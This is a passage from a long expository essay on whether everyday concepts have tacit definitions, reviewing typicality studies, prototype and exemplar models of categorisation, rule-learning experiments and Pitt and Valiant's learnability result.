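The figure of 0.97 exaggerates how much any two students agreed. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so the averages of two large groups can match almost perfectly even when the people in them do not. If the typical correlation between two people's ratings is r, and there are n people in each group, the expected correlation between the group averages is:

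nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Even if two people's ratings correlate at only 0.3 on average, the average ratings of two halves of 104 people each will correlate at about 0.98. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reports that when the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared people two at a time, the average correlation in his twenty groups ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. Barsalou also asked people to rate the same items twice, up to a month apart, and each person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.8.

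Barsalou concluded that people put concepts together as needed rather than keeping stable ones in long-term memory. He had found that American students rated robins as highly typical birds from their own point of view, but chose swans and peacocks when he asked them to take a Chinese point of view. Scott replies that these students were probably rating swans against a different concept, something like "bird from a Chinese point of view". Scott also points out that people mostly changed their ratings of items in the middle of the scale, where ratings have the most room to move. This seems a fair defence of stable concepts, though Rosch's averages describe a group, and perhaps no single student had that exact ordering in mind.

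Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested an explanation of typicality that they took from Wittgenstein. They chose twenty members of each of six categories and asked 400 students to list the attributes of some of these objects, with ninety seconds for each. They counted how many of the twenty members of a category had each attribute, then scored each object by adding up the counts for its attributes. An object therefore scored high if it shared many attributes with other members of its category. The scores correlated strongly with typicality, at between 0.84 and 0.94.

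Four categories had a single attribute that belonged to all twenty members, and two had none. Even the shared attributes often didn't help to distinguish members from non-members. "You eat", for example, applies to all fruit but also to other foods. When Rosch and Mervis explained this to the students, most insisted that there must be many common attributes, although they could not name one without a counterexample. The students may have been thinking of typical members, which share much more. The five most typical vehicles, which included cars, trucks and buses, had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and elevators, had two. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and trucks will get the impression that vehicles have a lot in common and that a definition must be easy to find.

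These results are good evidence that people have no definition of "vehicle" or "furniture" that they can state. They are weaker evidence against tacit definitions, which would not turn up on a student's list. The categories were also very broad, and Rosch and Mervis found many more attributes common to all members when they repeated the study with narrower categories such as "chair" and "car".

### Are bookends furniture?

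A category can have a definition even if some members are more typical than others, as long as membership itself is definite. Penguins are atypical birds, but few people doubt that they are birds. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) therefore asked about membership directly. Thirty students answered 540 yes-or-no questions about whether an item belonged to a category, then answered them all again in a later session. Another 24 students rated how typical the same items were.

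The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and often changed their own answers when asked again. They reversed about 22 per cent of their judgements about items of intermediate typicality, but under 3 per cent of those about clear cases.

Someone who believes in tacit definitions can explain the disagreement between students by supposing that each has a slightly different definition. The reversals are harder to explain, because a student who has an exact definition of furniture in mind, and who knows what bookends are, should give the same answer both times. Perhaps the definition is vague about small objects that stand on shelves, but then it is not exact. Or perhaps the student applied the definition carelessly. But if people so often misapply their definition in doubtful cases, their answers in those cases give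 little reason to think they have one.

Another explanation comes from Williamson's theory of vagueness, which holds that every boundary is sharp but nobody can know where it lies. Hampton (2007), in *Stability in Concepts and Evaluating the Truth of Generic Statements*, examined whether people see their own uncertainty as ignorance. Students sorted items into "clearly yes", "clearly not" and "intermediate", then unexpectedly had to choose reasons for each "intermediate". Overall, they chose ignorance about a third of the time. The other reasons were that the question was ambiguous, or that the answer depended on taking the category in a broad or a narrow sense.

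For fruit, vegetables, fish, insects and sciences, ignorance made up 49 per cent of the reasons people gave, and it was mostly ignorance about the particular item. For sports, tools and furniture, the figure was 8 per cent. People may be poor judges of their own reasons, but this difference makes sense, because a zoologist can say whether a sea creature is a fish, while nobody is an authority on whether bookends are furniture.

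Hampton also tested whether people at least know which cases are doubtful. One group of students could answer only yes or no, another could also say "maybe", and both repeated the task two weeks later. If people had a clear idea of where the doubtful region begins, the students with the extra option should have been more consistent in their definite answers. But the two groups were about equally consistent, at 83.2 per cent with two options and 83.7 per cent with three. In a smaller repetition of the study, students who called an item borderline gave the same answer the second time in only 20 per cent of cases. So replacing a rule that has one sharp line with a rule that has two, one on each side of a "maybe" zone, would not help.

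### Odd numbers that are better than others

In a well-known reply to the typicality experiments, *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated them with concepts that certainly have definitions ("odd number", "even number", "female" and "plane geometry figure") alongside familiar categories such as fruit and vehicles. People readily rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. On a seven-point scale like Rosch's, the number 3 averaged 1.6 and 447 averaged 3.7. People were also quicker to confirm that a good example belonged to its category, as they are with robins and birds.

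In a third experiment, new participants first had to say whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. They judged that "odd number" is well defined, with no number more odd than another. When they then rated the odd numbers, they again scored some higher than others.

People who know that an odd number leaves a remainder of one when divided by two have a definition of "odd number" and can use it whenever they need to. Graded ratings therefore do not show that a concept lacks a definition. These experiments only remove an argument against "fruit" having a definition, and give no reason to think it has one. They also leave McCloskey and Glucksberg's reversals unexplained. People can correct a slip about 447 by looking at the last digit, but it is not clear what they should check to correct a mistake about bookends.

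### The core and the quick test

Armstrong and colleagues outlined a theory that would explain why even a precisely defined category such as "odd number" has typical and untypical examples. On this theory, a concept has a core, which settles what belongs to the category, and a separate identification procedure, which gives quick answers based on easily noticed features. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent. *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes* (de Vries, 2018) sketches the typical grandmother as having grey hair and twinkly eyes and handing out homemade biscuits. The identification procedure might use such features, for example when people at a party guess who is a grandmother. They would rely on the core instead if they learned that a dark-haired woman of forty has a daughter with a baby.

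Cores would also help explain how people combine concepts. A pet fish is something that is both a pet and a fish. De Vries describes an objection that Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made in 1981 to theories that replace definitions with typical examples. If people understood "pet fish" by blending a typical pet with a typical fish, the best example ought to be something like a furry, cuddly herring.

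However, although the theory protects definitions, it weakens the argument from reliable sorting. If people do most everyday sorting with the identification procedure, then reliable sorting is evidence that they have a good procedure, and the evidence for a core must come from somewhere else. That evidence is easy to find for "grandmother", because people can state the core and will let it overrule their first impression, but nobody has managed to say what the core of "furniture" is.

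If the students had a tacit core for "furniture", their answers should also have been steadier when McCloskey and Glucksberg asked them about membership. A defender could say that they relied on the quick procedure even then, but then it is hard to see when anybody uses the core, or what evidence there could be for it. Armstrong and colleagues themselves argued in the same paper that lists of features in general are too impoverished to describe the categories in people's minds.

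Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed a more cautious version of the theory, in which only some concepts have a definition as well as a prototype, a summary of the features usual in the category. De Vries explains that they put "grandmother" and "bird" in this group. For "chair" and "red", they thought that similarity to the prototype decides membership. "Tall" has no prototype at all, because however tall something is, something else could be taller. De Vries argues that "genius" is like "tall" in this respect. Many people think of Einstein as the perfect genius, but they do not judge how much of a genius somebody is by how closely that person resembles Einstein. On this view, finding that one word has a definition is very little evidence that another word has one.

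### One scale for typicality and membership

Hampton thinks that most everyday concepts can do without a separate core. Osherson and Smith had argued that typicality and membership must come from different psychological processes, since robins and penguins are equally birds but are not equally typical. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, answers that both could still depend on the same thing. Let s be how similar an item is to what a person has in mind for the category. Typicality, T, and degree of membership, M, are then two functions of s:

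T = t(s)

M = m(s)

As similarity increases, T keeps rising, while M stays close to 0 at first, climbs through a borderline region, and levels off close to 1. Similarly, a teacher can use one set of marks both to rank students and to decide who passes. Robins and penguins are both well above the pass mark for "bird", but robins have higher marks.

Hampton compared this model with McCloskey and Glucksberg's results for 482 items in 17 categories, using the proportion of "yes" answers to measure M. The proportion rose with average typicality along an S-shaped curve, much as the model predicts. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton traced some of the departures from the model to unfamiliar items, and some to associations that affect typicality ratings but have nothing to do with membership.

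The curve alone does not rule out definitions. If each person had an exact definition, some strict and some generous, nearly everyone would include the typical items and only people with generous definitions would include the marginal ones, so the proportion of "yes" answers would still rise with typicality. The reversals are better evidence for Hampton's view, because there the same person gave different answers. On his account, people weight the features differently on different occasions. This hardly matters for an item that has nearly all of the features, but it can push a doubtful item to either side of the threshold.

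People also make judgements that no set of classical definitions would allow. In a 1982 study that Hampton describes, people were willing to say that chairs are furniture and that car seats and ski lifts are chairs, but denied that car seats and ski lifts are furniture. If the definition of "chair" included being furniture, anything that met it would have to be furniture too. Judgements based on similarity don't have to follow this rule, because a car seat can resemble a chair in one way and a chair can resemble typical furniture in another.

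Hampton found the same pattern with clocks and other items, so it does not depend on whether people normally call a car seat a chair. People readily call Big Ben a clock and accept that a clock is a kind of furniture, but they do not accept that Big Ben is furniture. They may well be switching between a loose and a strict sense of "chair" or "clock", but then anyone who explains their answers by a definition has to say which sense it captures.

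In later experiments, Martin Jönsson and Hampton asked students to compare pairs of sentences such as "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". The students tended to think the first sentence was more likely to be true, although it can't be true unless the second is too. They made this mistake less often when they saw the two sentences one after the other and had to call each of them true or false. So people can work out what "all sofas" must include when the task encourages it, but otherwise they often seem to think about ordinary sofas.

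### Raccoons, skunks and cups of tea

The best evidence for something like a core comes from cases where appearances mislead. Frank Keil's *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989) describes experiments in which children heard about a raccoon that doctors had shaved, dyed black, and given a white stripe and a sac of smelly liquid, so that it looked just like a skunk. Most five-year-olds said that it was a skunk, while most nine-year-olds said that it was still a raccoon. But when the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, even the older children said that it had become a bird feeder.

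The older children evidently did not judge animals by looks alone. They seem to have believed that what an animal is depends on its parents or its insides, which the doctors had not changed. But someone can believe that there is something special about a raccoon's insides without having any idea what it is, and they cannot use that belief to work out which animals are raccoons. Malt similarly observes that adults' concepts of natural kinds seem to have something much more like a core than their concepts of artefacts do, even though people often do not know any necessary and sufficient features for natural kinds.

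Keil's results refute any theory that people sort animals only by visible similarity. Hampton's broader notion of a prototype allows for hidden features and beliefs about cause and effect. In his example, nearly all tyres are both black and round, but a white round object could more easily be a tyre than a black square one, because a tyre has to be round to work. Similarly, a child could give more weight to a raccoon's parents than to its stripe. Some psychologists think a theory this flexible is no longer a prototype theory, but it still has no rule that fixes the boundary of the category.

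People do seem to know the hidden feature of water, since most adults can say that it is H2O. In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. They thought tea was about 90 per cent H2O and swamp water only about 70 per cent, though they would call only the swamp water "water". In general, the estimates did not separate the liquids people call water from those they don't. Whether people called a liquid water also depended on where it came from, where it was found and what they used it for.

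A defender of the chemical definition can reply that tea gets another name because people care about its flavour, and that anyone would agree a cup of tea is mostly water. This is a reasonable point about what the pure substance is, but it does not explain how people decide which impure liquids to call water, and nearly all the water people encounter is impure.

### Looking for definitions in comprehension

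Experimenters who looked for extra mental work in understanding words such as "convince" found none. In *Against Definitions* (1980), Jerry Fodor, Merrill Garrett, Edward Walker and Cornelia Parkes looked instead for hidden structure in verbs such as "kill", which supposedly means "cause to die". To detect this structure, which is not visible in a sentence, they used people's judgements of how closely two of the sentence's words are related.

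The method works for grammar. "John expected Mary to leave" and "John persuaded Mary to leave" look alike but have different structures. John did something to Mary when he persuaded her, but he expected an event, Mary's leaving. People's judgements about which words belong together reflect this difference. If "kill" meant "cause to die", a similar hidden difference should exist between "John killed Mary" and "John bit Mary", because John would have caused an event, Mary's dying, whereas biting is something he did to her. Fodor and his colleagues found no sign of such a difference with verbs like "kill".

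This method, too, may not be subtle enough. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) also points out that a concept can have structure in more than one way. It may contain other concepts, as a sentence contains words, so that nobody could think about killing without also thinking about dying. Or people who have the concept may just be disposed to draw certain inferences, such as from "John killed Mary" to "Mary died". Fodor's experiment is evidence against definitions of the first kind, but a person could still have a tacit definition that plays no part in ordinary reading and is used only when there is something to work out.

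### Different versions of the same concept

Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), tried to count how many versions of a concept such as "bird" people have. Psychologists often write as though all competent speakers had the same one. The researchers asked people how similar various animals are and which features each has, and asked the same about politicians. They then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern, without fixing the number of groups in advance. The sample probably missed some versions, so they also borrowed a method from ecology for estimating how many species live in an area when only some have been seen.

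The results showed that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty versions of its meaning across the population. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others would share their answers.

These versions are patterns in judgements about similarity and features, so the result does not mean that people disagree about which animals are penguins. Two people may disagree about whether penguins are more like chickens or whales and still pick out the same birds at the zoo. But the result does count against the idea that all speakers share a single tacit definition that determines what they think penguins are like. Each speaker could have a private definition instead, but then their agreement at the zoo would need explaining. The obvious explanation is that penguins don't look much like anything else there, which would explain their agreement equally well if none of them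 had a definition.

### Sorting with a dictionary

Another way to test whether people sort by a particular definition is to give it to them and see whether their answers change. Kevin Tobia did this in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), because judges often use dictionaries to decide what the words of a statute ordinarily mean. One of the words was "vehicle", which legal philosophers have debated for decades using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Tobia asked some people whether things such as cars, bicycles, aeroplanes and canoes are vehicles. Others had to answer using only a dictionary definition, with an invented word in place of "vehicle". The participants included judges, law students and members of the public.

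The two methods often gave different answers, and the people given the dictionary definition tended to include more things. It defined a vehicle, roughly, as a means of carrying or transporting something, which covers many things that people would hesitate to call vehicles. Evidently people do not have this definition in mind when they sort by the word alone. They might have a narrower one that lexicographers have failed to write down, but Tobia's experiment provides no evidence of one.

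The dictionary definition isn't exact either. Someone reading it must still decide whether roller skates transport the skater or the skater does the work. Legislators write more detailed definitions to prevent such questions, and this works for a while. Hampton notes that they have to change the rules again whenever a new kind of case appears, as they did when electric scooters arrived on city streets.

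## How could anyone sort reliably without a definition?

When electric scooters arrived, legislators had to rewrite their definitions, but other people didn't need the new definitions to see that a scooter is more like a moped than a pram. Many psychologists think that everyday sorting consists largely of comparisons like this. They have built mathematical models of the idea to test whether comparison alone is enough to sort things reliably, and whether people sort the way the models do.

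The models differ mainly in what they compare a new case with. A prototype model uses a summary of each category stored in the mind, while an exemplar model uses memories of individual members (the exemplars) and needs no summary.

### Adding up features

Hampton's pass mark for membership becomes a threshold in *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, where a prototype is a set of weighted properties. Something belongs to the category if the weights of the properties it has add up to enough:

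w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

Each x is 1 if the thing has the property and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the weight of that property, and θ is the threshold.

Hampton's example is sport, whose properties include being competitive, requiring training and involving physical exertion. Suppose somebody gives these properties weights of 3, 2 and 4, and counts anything that scores at least 5 as a sport. Tennis scores 9. Mountaineering, which isn't usually a competition, scores 6. Chess scores exactly 5 and just qualifies, while throwing a frisbee around in the park scores 4 and doesn't. A slightly lower weight for training would exclude chess.

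With these numbers, the sum is equivalent to "any two of the three", but with twenty properties of unequal weight, the equivalent statement in words could be very long. Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that a similarity rule corresponds to complex logical expressions of this sort, which would explain why people can't produce one when a psychologist asks. Someone whose brain used a weighted sum wouldn't have a classical definition in mind, though it is debatable whether they would have a definition of another kind.

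The weights also seem to change with context. In one of Hampton's studies, 54 per cent of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 80 per cent of another sample agreed that it is "a machine that is a vehicle". Hampton's explanation is that mentioning machines makes people think more about motors and moving parts, and less about roads. If so, the formula has to include how the question affects the weights.

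A finding that people who weight the features differently also sort differently would be good evidence for the model. Hampton and Alessia Passanisi asked Sicilian students twice, a week apart, how typical various members of a category were and how important various features were. Each student was fairly consistent, but students who agreed about which sports were typical were no more likely than others to agree about which features mattered. A later study by Farah Djalal and colleagues, which asked about membership instead of typicality, found that the features a person listed or endorsed did predict that person's own judgements better than somebody else's. So people have some idea of which features they use, but perhaps not a very good one.

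A weighted sum of this kind also can't handle some very easy categories. Two socks match if both are black or both are white. Let x₁ be 1 if the left sock is black, and x₂ be 1 if the right one is. Two white socks match and score 0, so the threshold must be 0 or less. One black sock and one white sock don't match, so w₁ and w₂ must each be below the threshold. But then two black socks score w₁ + w₂, which is even further below the threshold, although they match. The model works only if "same colour" is already one of its features. Hampton accepts a similar point about cars, since a car needs a motor that turns its wheels, not just a motor and some wheels.

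### Comparing with remembered cases

The standard exemplar model comes from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. It starts with the distance d between the new case and each remembered one, and converts this distance into a similarity:

s = exp(−c·d)

An identical case has a similarity of 1, and similarity shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The number c, the sensitivity, determines how fast it shrinks. The probability that a person puts the new case in category A is then the summed similarity to A's exemplars, divided by the summed similarity to all the exemplars:

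P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Suppose that someone has seen six leaves from two kinds of plant. The leaves from plant A were 1, 2 and 9 centimetres long, and those from plant B were 6, 7 and 8. They now find another leaf of 9 centimetres. With c = 1, the similarities are:

| Remembered leaf | Plant | Distance from 9 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | A | 7 | 0.0009 |
| 9 | A | 0 | 1.0000 |
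| 6 | B | 3 | 0.0498 |
| 7 | B | 2 | 0.1353 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0.3679 |

The sums are about 1.001 for A and 0.553 for B, so the probability of answering A is 1.001/1.554, or about 0.64. A person who remembered only the averages would compare the new leaf with 4 for A and 7 for B. The distances are 5 and 2, the similarities are about 0.007 and 0.135, and the probability of answering A is about 0.05.

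The better answer depends on where the earlier 9-centimetre leaf came from. If it came from plant B and was mislabelled, the averages give the right answer. But if plant A has both short and long leaves, the average of 4 describes a leaf the plant may never produce.

The probability depends on the sensitivity, c, as well as on the remembered cases. With c = 0.1, the same six leaves give A a probability of about 0.44, because the 9 now hardly stands out from its neighbours. With c = 3, the probability is about 0.95. So a person's answer could change as they became better at telling the cases apart, even if they remembered exactly the same ones.

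### Patterns that nobody had seen

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele published what became the classic evidence for prototypes. They drew patterns of nine dots, then made distorted copies by moving the dots. Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) describe Posner and Keele's third experiment in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*. People learned to sort four distorted copies of each of three patterns, making 37.5 errors on average as they learned. They never saw the original patterns during training, but when tested they classified the originals about as well as the copies they had practised on, and better than new copies.

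People seem to have averaged the copies and stored the result. However, Posner and Keele say in their abstract, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, that it is unclear whether people extract the average while learning or only when they first see the original pattern.

An exemplar model doesn't need to store an average. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that a practised copy may be very similar only to itself, whereas the original resembles many of the copies, so the original's summed similarity can be high even though nobody has seen it. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, went further by simulating a memory that stores a separate trace of every experience. Given only the name of a category, the simulation activates all the relevant traces together and produces something like the category's prototype. A person with such a memory could describe a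 typical bird without having stored a description of one.

People also forget the practised copies faster than they forget how to classify the originals, which had seemed to show that they store the two separately. Medin and Schaffer (1978) replied in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that a single store is enough. If forgetting makes all the memories easier to confuse, a practised item loses the advantage of exactly matching its own memory, while an item that depended on several moderately good matches loses less. In their illustration, the model classified an old pattern and a new one about equally well at first, and forgetting then reduced its accuracy more on the old one.

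Van Maldegem and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with three standard image-recognition networks. None showed the full human pattern, but two classified the unseen originals more accurately than new copies. Evidently, a system can be somewhat better at classifying the average even if nobody designed it to form prototypes.

### Closer to the average but harder to learn

Both theories predict that people will classify the average item well, so Medin and Schaffer needed a case where the theories disagree. Their model multiplies the similarities on different features. A shop mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but its lifelessness brings the product close to zero. Nosofsky's formula has the same property, because exp(−c(d₁ + d₂)) equals exp(−cd₁) × exp(−cd₂). A few very close matches therefore count for more than many moderate ones.

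They asked 32 people to learn which of nine cards belonged to category A and which to category B. The cards showed shapes that differed in colour, form, size and number. Writing 1 and 0 for the two possible values of each feature, the categories were:

- A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The usual value of every feature in A is 1, so A's prototype is 1111. The card 1110 matches the prototype on three features and 1010 matches it on only two, so on a prototype model 1110 should be at least as easy to learn. On an exemplar model 1110 should be harder, because it differs by a single feature from one other card in A and two in B, whereas 1010 has two such neighbours in A and none in B. People made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts.

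When Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces, the difference in errors was reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who learned to sort all nine faces. Tests of how people classified new items also did little to distinguish between the models. In the experiment with shapes, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.81 for the exemplar model and 0.79 for the rival models.

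These categories have an exact rule, although it isn't obvious. A card belongs to A if at least two of its first, third and fourth features are 1. Someone using this rule would treat 1110 and 1010 alike, because they differ only in the second feature, which in the experiment with faces was the distance between the eyes. After people had practised further, Medin and Schaffer asked them to sort the faces as fast as they could, and all 14 successful learners were faster with 1010 than with 1110. They had learned to sort reliably, but they don't seem to have been using the exact rule.

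The people sorting the cards may have been using another rule. In 1994 Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed that people often settle on a simple rule that mostly works, such as "large ones are A", and memorise the exceptions. That would also make some cards easier than others. The proposal seems realistic, since many people learn spelling this way.

### Which model fits people better?

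J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued in the 1990s that people begin by sorting with prototypes and later rely on exemplars, the particular examples they remember. They had people sort fourteen nonsense words into two categories. One category might be built around "gafuzi" and the other around "livamo", with most words differing from their prototype by a single letter. Each category also had an exception, such as "livazo", which belonged with "gafuzi" despite looking like "livamo". Early on, people put the exceptions in the wrong category, as a prototype model predicts. Later they sorted the exceptions correctly, which a prototype model can't predict without also predicting mistakes on the typical words.

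But the leaf example shows that a change in sensitivity could have the same effect. A person who finds the words hard to tell apart will group "livazo" with its many lookalikes at first, then classify it correctly once the word is familiar. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed that exemplars alone can produce the pattern. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026), a model that doesn't fully follow either theory makes early mistakes on the exceptions and gets them right later.

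In 2024 Arjun Devraj, Thomas Griffiths and Qiong Zhang studied the effects of forgetting by repeating the nonsense-word task with a new schedule. Each word appeared often at first and then less and less, which is closer to how people encounter things in ordinary life. As the gaps grew, accuracy fell and the exemplar model's advantage shrank. The researchers concluded that people fall back on a prototype when individual memories are no longer worth keeping.

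Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, gave a simpler explanation. The prototype and exemplar models differ mostly in their predictions about exceptions, so when people forget the exceptions, the prototype model will appear to catch up even if nobody has formed a prototype. An exemplar model in which memories fade at a constant rate reproduced the results of both versions of the task. A model that mixes exemplars with prototypes did too, but Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the exemplar model because it needs fewer assumptions and agrees better with earlier findings. Those are reasonable grounds for preferring it, though they don't directly show what people had in mind.

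Other experiments favour prototypes. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* tested whether people trained to remember particular animals in particular scenes would classify new animals by comparing them with those memories, as the researchers expected. The prototype model gave the best fit for 41 of the 71 participants and the exemplar model for only 14. Neither model fitted the answers of another 15 better than chance.

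There are also models in between. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes one called SUSTAIN, which represents a category by a few clusters. It could store plant A as a group of short leaves and a separate long one, which seems a sensible summary of that plant.

Gregory Murphy, a psychologist who has criticised exemplar theory, doubts that such experiments tell us much about ordinary concepts. *The Big Book of Concepts*, Metapsychology's review of Murphy's book of the same name, reports the complaint that everyday categories have many more members and a richer structure than the artificial ones, and are easier to learn. It is harder to believe that people recall every dog they have ever met than that they remember nine cards. Medin and Schaffer anticipated this and suggested that people may answer from the first memory that comes to mind.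 Prototypes have trouble with real categories too. Hampton mentions an experiment in which Lance Rips asked people about a round object that was too big for a basketball and, by the same amount, too small for a typical watermelon. They thought it was probably a watermelon, since watermelons vary in size and basketballs don't. A prototype that recorded only the average size would leave out this variation.

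It can be difficult to tell what a learner has stored, even for the experimenter who built it. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, simulated learners that memorise how each verb behaves and cannot generalise from one verb to another. Researchers studying a language model had found that differences between classes of verbs appeared before differences within a class, and had taken this as a sign of abstraction. One of the simulated memorisers passed the same test in 85 per cent of runs. The test for classes needed only a consistent difference, however small, while the test for individual verbs needed a difference of a certain size, so the classes tended to come first. The same difficulty arises in inferring a tacit definition from the order in which people learn things.

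### Short formulas and short programs

Rules have a longer history in these experiments than prototypes do. *The Classical View*, a chapter on the theory that concepts have definitions, notes that researchers took that theory for granted in most of the significant experiments on artificial concepts between 1920 and 1970. The experimenter chose a rule and the participant tried to find it. People can do this, but some rules are much harder to find than others, and neither prototypes nor exemplars make it obvious why.

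In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared how hard it was to learn six types of rule for sorting objects with three yes-or-no features. Jacob Feldman tested a far wider range of rules and proposed an explanation of their results in 2000. He found that concepts are harder to learn when their shortest logical formula is longer, measuring length by how many times the formula mentions a feature. "Black" has a length of 1, and "black and triangular, or white and square" has a length of 4. One natural interpretation is that people are looking for the formula.

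Here are five of the six types, with the true shortest lengths when a formula may use only "and", "or" and "not":

| What belongs | Shortest length | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Black things | 1 | Easiest |
| Black triangles and white squares | 4 | Next easiest |
| Large black things and small triangles | 4 | Harder |
| Anything with at least two of: black, triangular, large | 5 | About the same as the row above |
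| Anything with an odd number of: black, triangular, large | 10 | Hardest |

The fit is good but not perfect. People find the third concept harder than the second, although both have a length of 4. Feldman had given the third a length of 6 because his method of shortening formulas didn't always find the shortest. Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order. Feldman also found that a category is easier to learn when its members are the minority, although swapping its members and non-members doesn't change the length of its formula. An exemplar model can also account for the order in the table if it learns which features to attend to. A learner can ignore size when telling black triangles and white squares from the rest, but must attend to all three features for the third concept.

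Noah Goodman, Joshua Tenenbaum, Feldman and Griffiths took a different approach in 2008. In their model, a learner considers many possible rules and gives each a degree of belief, which depends on how simple the rule is and how well it fits:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × exp(−b × number of errors)

P(rule) is higher for shorter rules, and b determines how heavily mistakes count against a rule. To classify something new, the learner adds up the belief in every rule that would include it. If the learner's beliefs in three rules are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third include the new case, the probability of saying "yes" is 0.7. Cases that satisfy most of the plausible rules come out as typical, and those that satisfy few as doubtful. Goodman and colleagues applied the model to Medin and Schaffer's nine cards, and it fitted people's answers well.

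A learner of this kind uses only rules but need not have settled on a definition. Each rule is a candidate definition, and the learner's answers may not match any single rule.

Other researchers treat concepts as short programs, which can express much more than "and", "or" and "not". Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) had people learn 108 concepts, some of which depended on the other objects present, such as having the same shape as something blue. They compared sets of basic operations by how well each predicted the course of people's learning. The best sets included a wide range of logical operations and ways of expressing "some" and "all". A prototype made of fixed features could not represent such a relation between objects, and people's success in learning these concepts is probably the best argument for rules in this literature.

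Finding the right program is hard because there are so many possible programs. In 2024, Joshua Rule and colleagues described a model that reduces the search by looking for ways to revise a program instead of trying out complete programs one after another. On 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another, it matched human learning better than rival models did, with far less searching. Its search would fit within conservative estimates of how much thinking people had time for. However, people doing these tasks know that there is a rule to find, while a child learning the word "dog" doesn't know that.

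### Easy to learn, hard to define

Sometimes a learner can quickly become good at sorting even though finding the defining rule would take impractically long. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved this in 1988, in the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing a learner needs.

One of their examples is a category with three alternative lists of conditions. Imagine a club that admits anyone who is:

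(a member and an adult) or (a guest and with a host) or (a musician and playing tonight)

Each bracket is a term, so this is a three-term formula. A new doorkeeper doesn't know the rule, but can watch who gets in and who doesn't. The doorkeeper also sees many other features of each person that may or may not matter, such as whether they are wearing a hat.

Suppose the doorkeeper insists on a three-term formula that fits everyone so far. Pitt and Valiant showed that finding one is as hard as the famous puzzle of colouring the dots in a network with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. They translated each dot into a person the club admits and each line into a person it turns away. Any term that let in the people for two joined dots would also let in the person for the line between them, who should be turned away. So the three terms must divide up the dots as three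 colours would, and a fast way of finding the formula would also be a fast way of colouring networks.

The doorkeeper can avoid the puzzle by describing the category differently. Everyone the club admits satisfies at least one whole bracket. So if the doorkeeper picks one condition from each bracket, say "member, guest or musician", everyone inside meets at least one of the three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick. Anyone who passes all eight of these requirements must satisfy a whole bracket, because a person who failed every bracket would lack one condition from each, and those three conditions would make up one of the eight. Writing a to f for the six conditions:

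(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f) = (a or c or e) and (a or c or f) and … and (b or d or f)

The doorkeeper can learn the right-hand side by crossing out requirements. The doorkeeper starts with a list of every possible requirement of up to three alternatives, including negative ones such as "not wearing a hat". Twenty features give about ten thousand requirements. Each time the club admits somebody, the doorkeeper crosses out every requirement that this person fails. The club's real requirements are never crossed out, so the doorkeeper never lets in anyone who should be kept out. At first the doorkeeper will wrongly turn some people away, but these mistakes become rare after a manageable number of admissions. That number grows roughly with the cube of the number of features.

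The doorkeeper can then sort visitors almost perfectly without having found the three brackets. A colleague who inferred from this record that the doorkeeper must know the club's short rule would be mistaken. The doorkeeper has been applying an exact rule, but it is a very long list. This gives defenders of tacit definitions a reason to be careful about which definition they infer from reliable sorting, especially since an exemplar learner wouldn't have even the list.

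The promise of few mistakes holds only if future visitors come from the same mix of people as the earlier ones. The claim that the three brackets are hard to find assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in the large class called NP, which includes colouring networks. Computer scientists write this assumption as RP ≠ NP, and most of them believe it. If it were false, the doorkeeper could find a suitable three-term formula quickly as well. Even if it is true, it implies only that no fast method works for every such category, so a patient doorkeeper might well guess this particular club's rule.

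## Could the definition be in the mind but hidden from its owner?

Unlike the doorkeeper, who could have read the long list aloud, most speakers of a language could not state the rules of its grammar. Yet English speakers reliably tell English sentences from jumbles of words, even when nobody has uttered the sentences before. Someone who believes in a tacit definition of "tiger" or "knowledge" can therefore point to this ability, which hidden rules already seem to explain.

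### A grammar that its speakers cannot state

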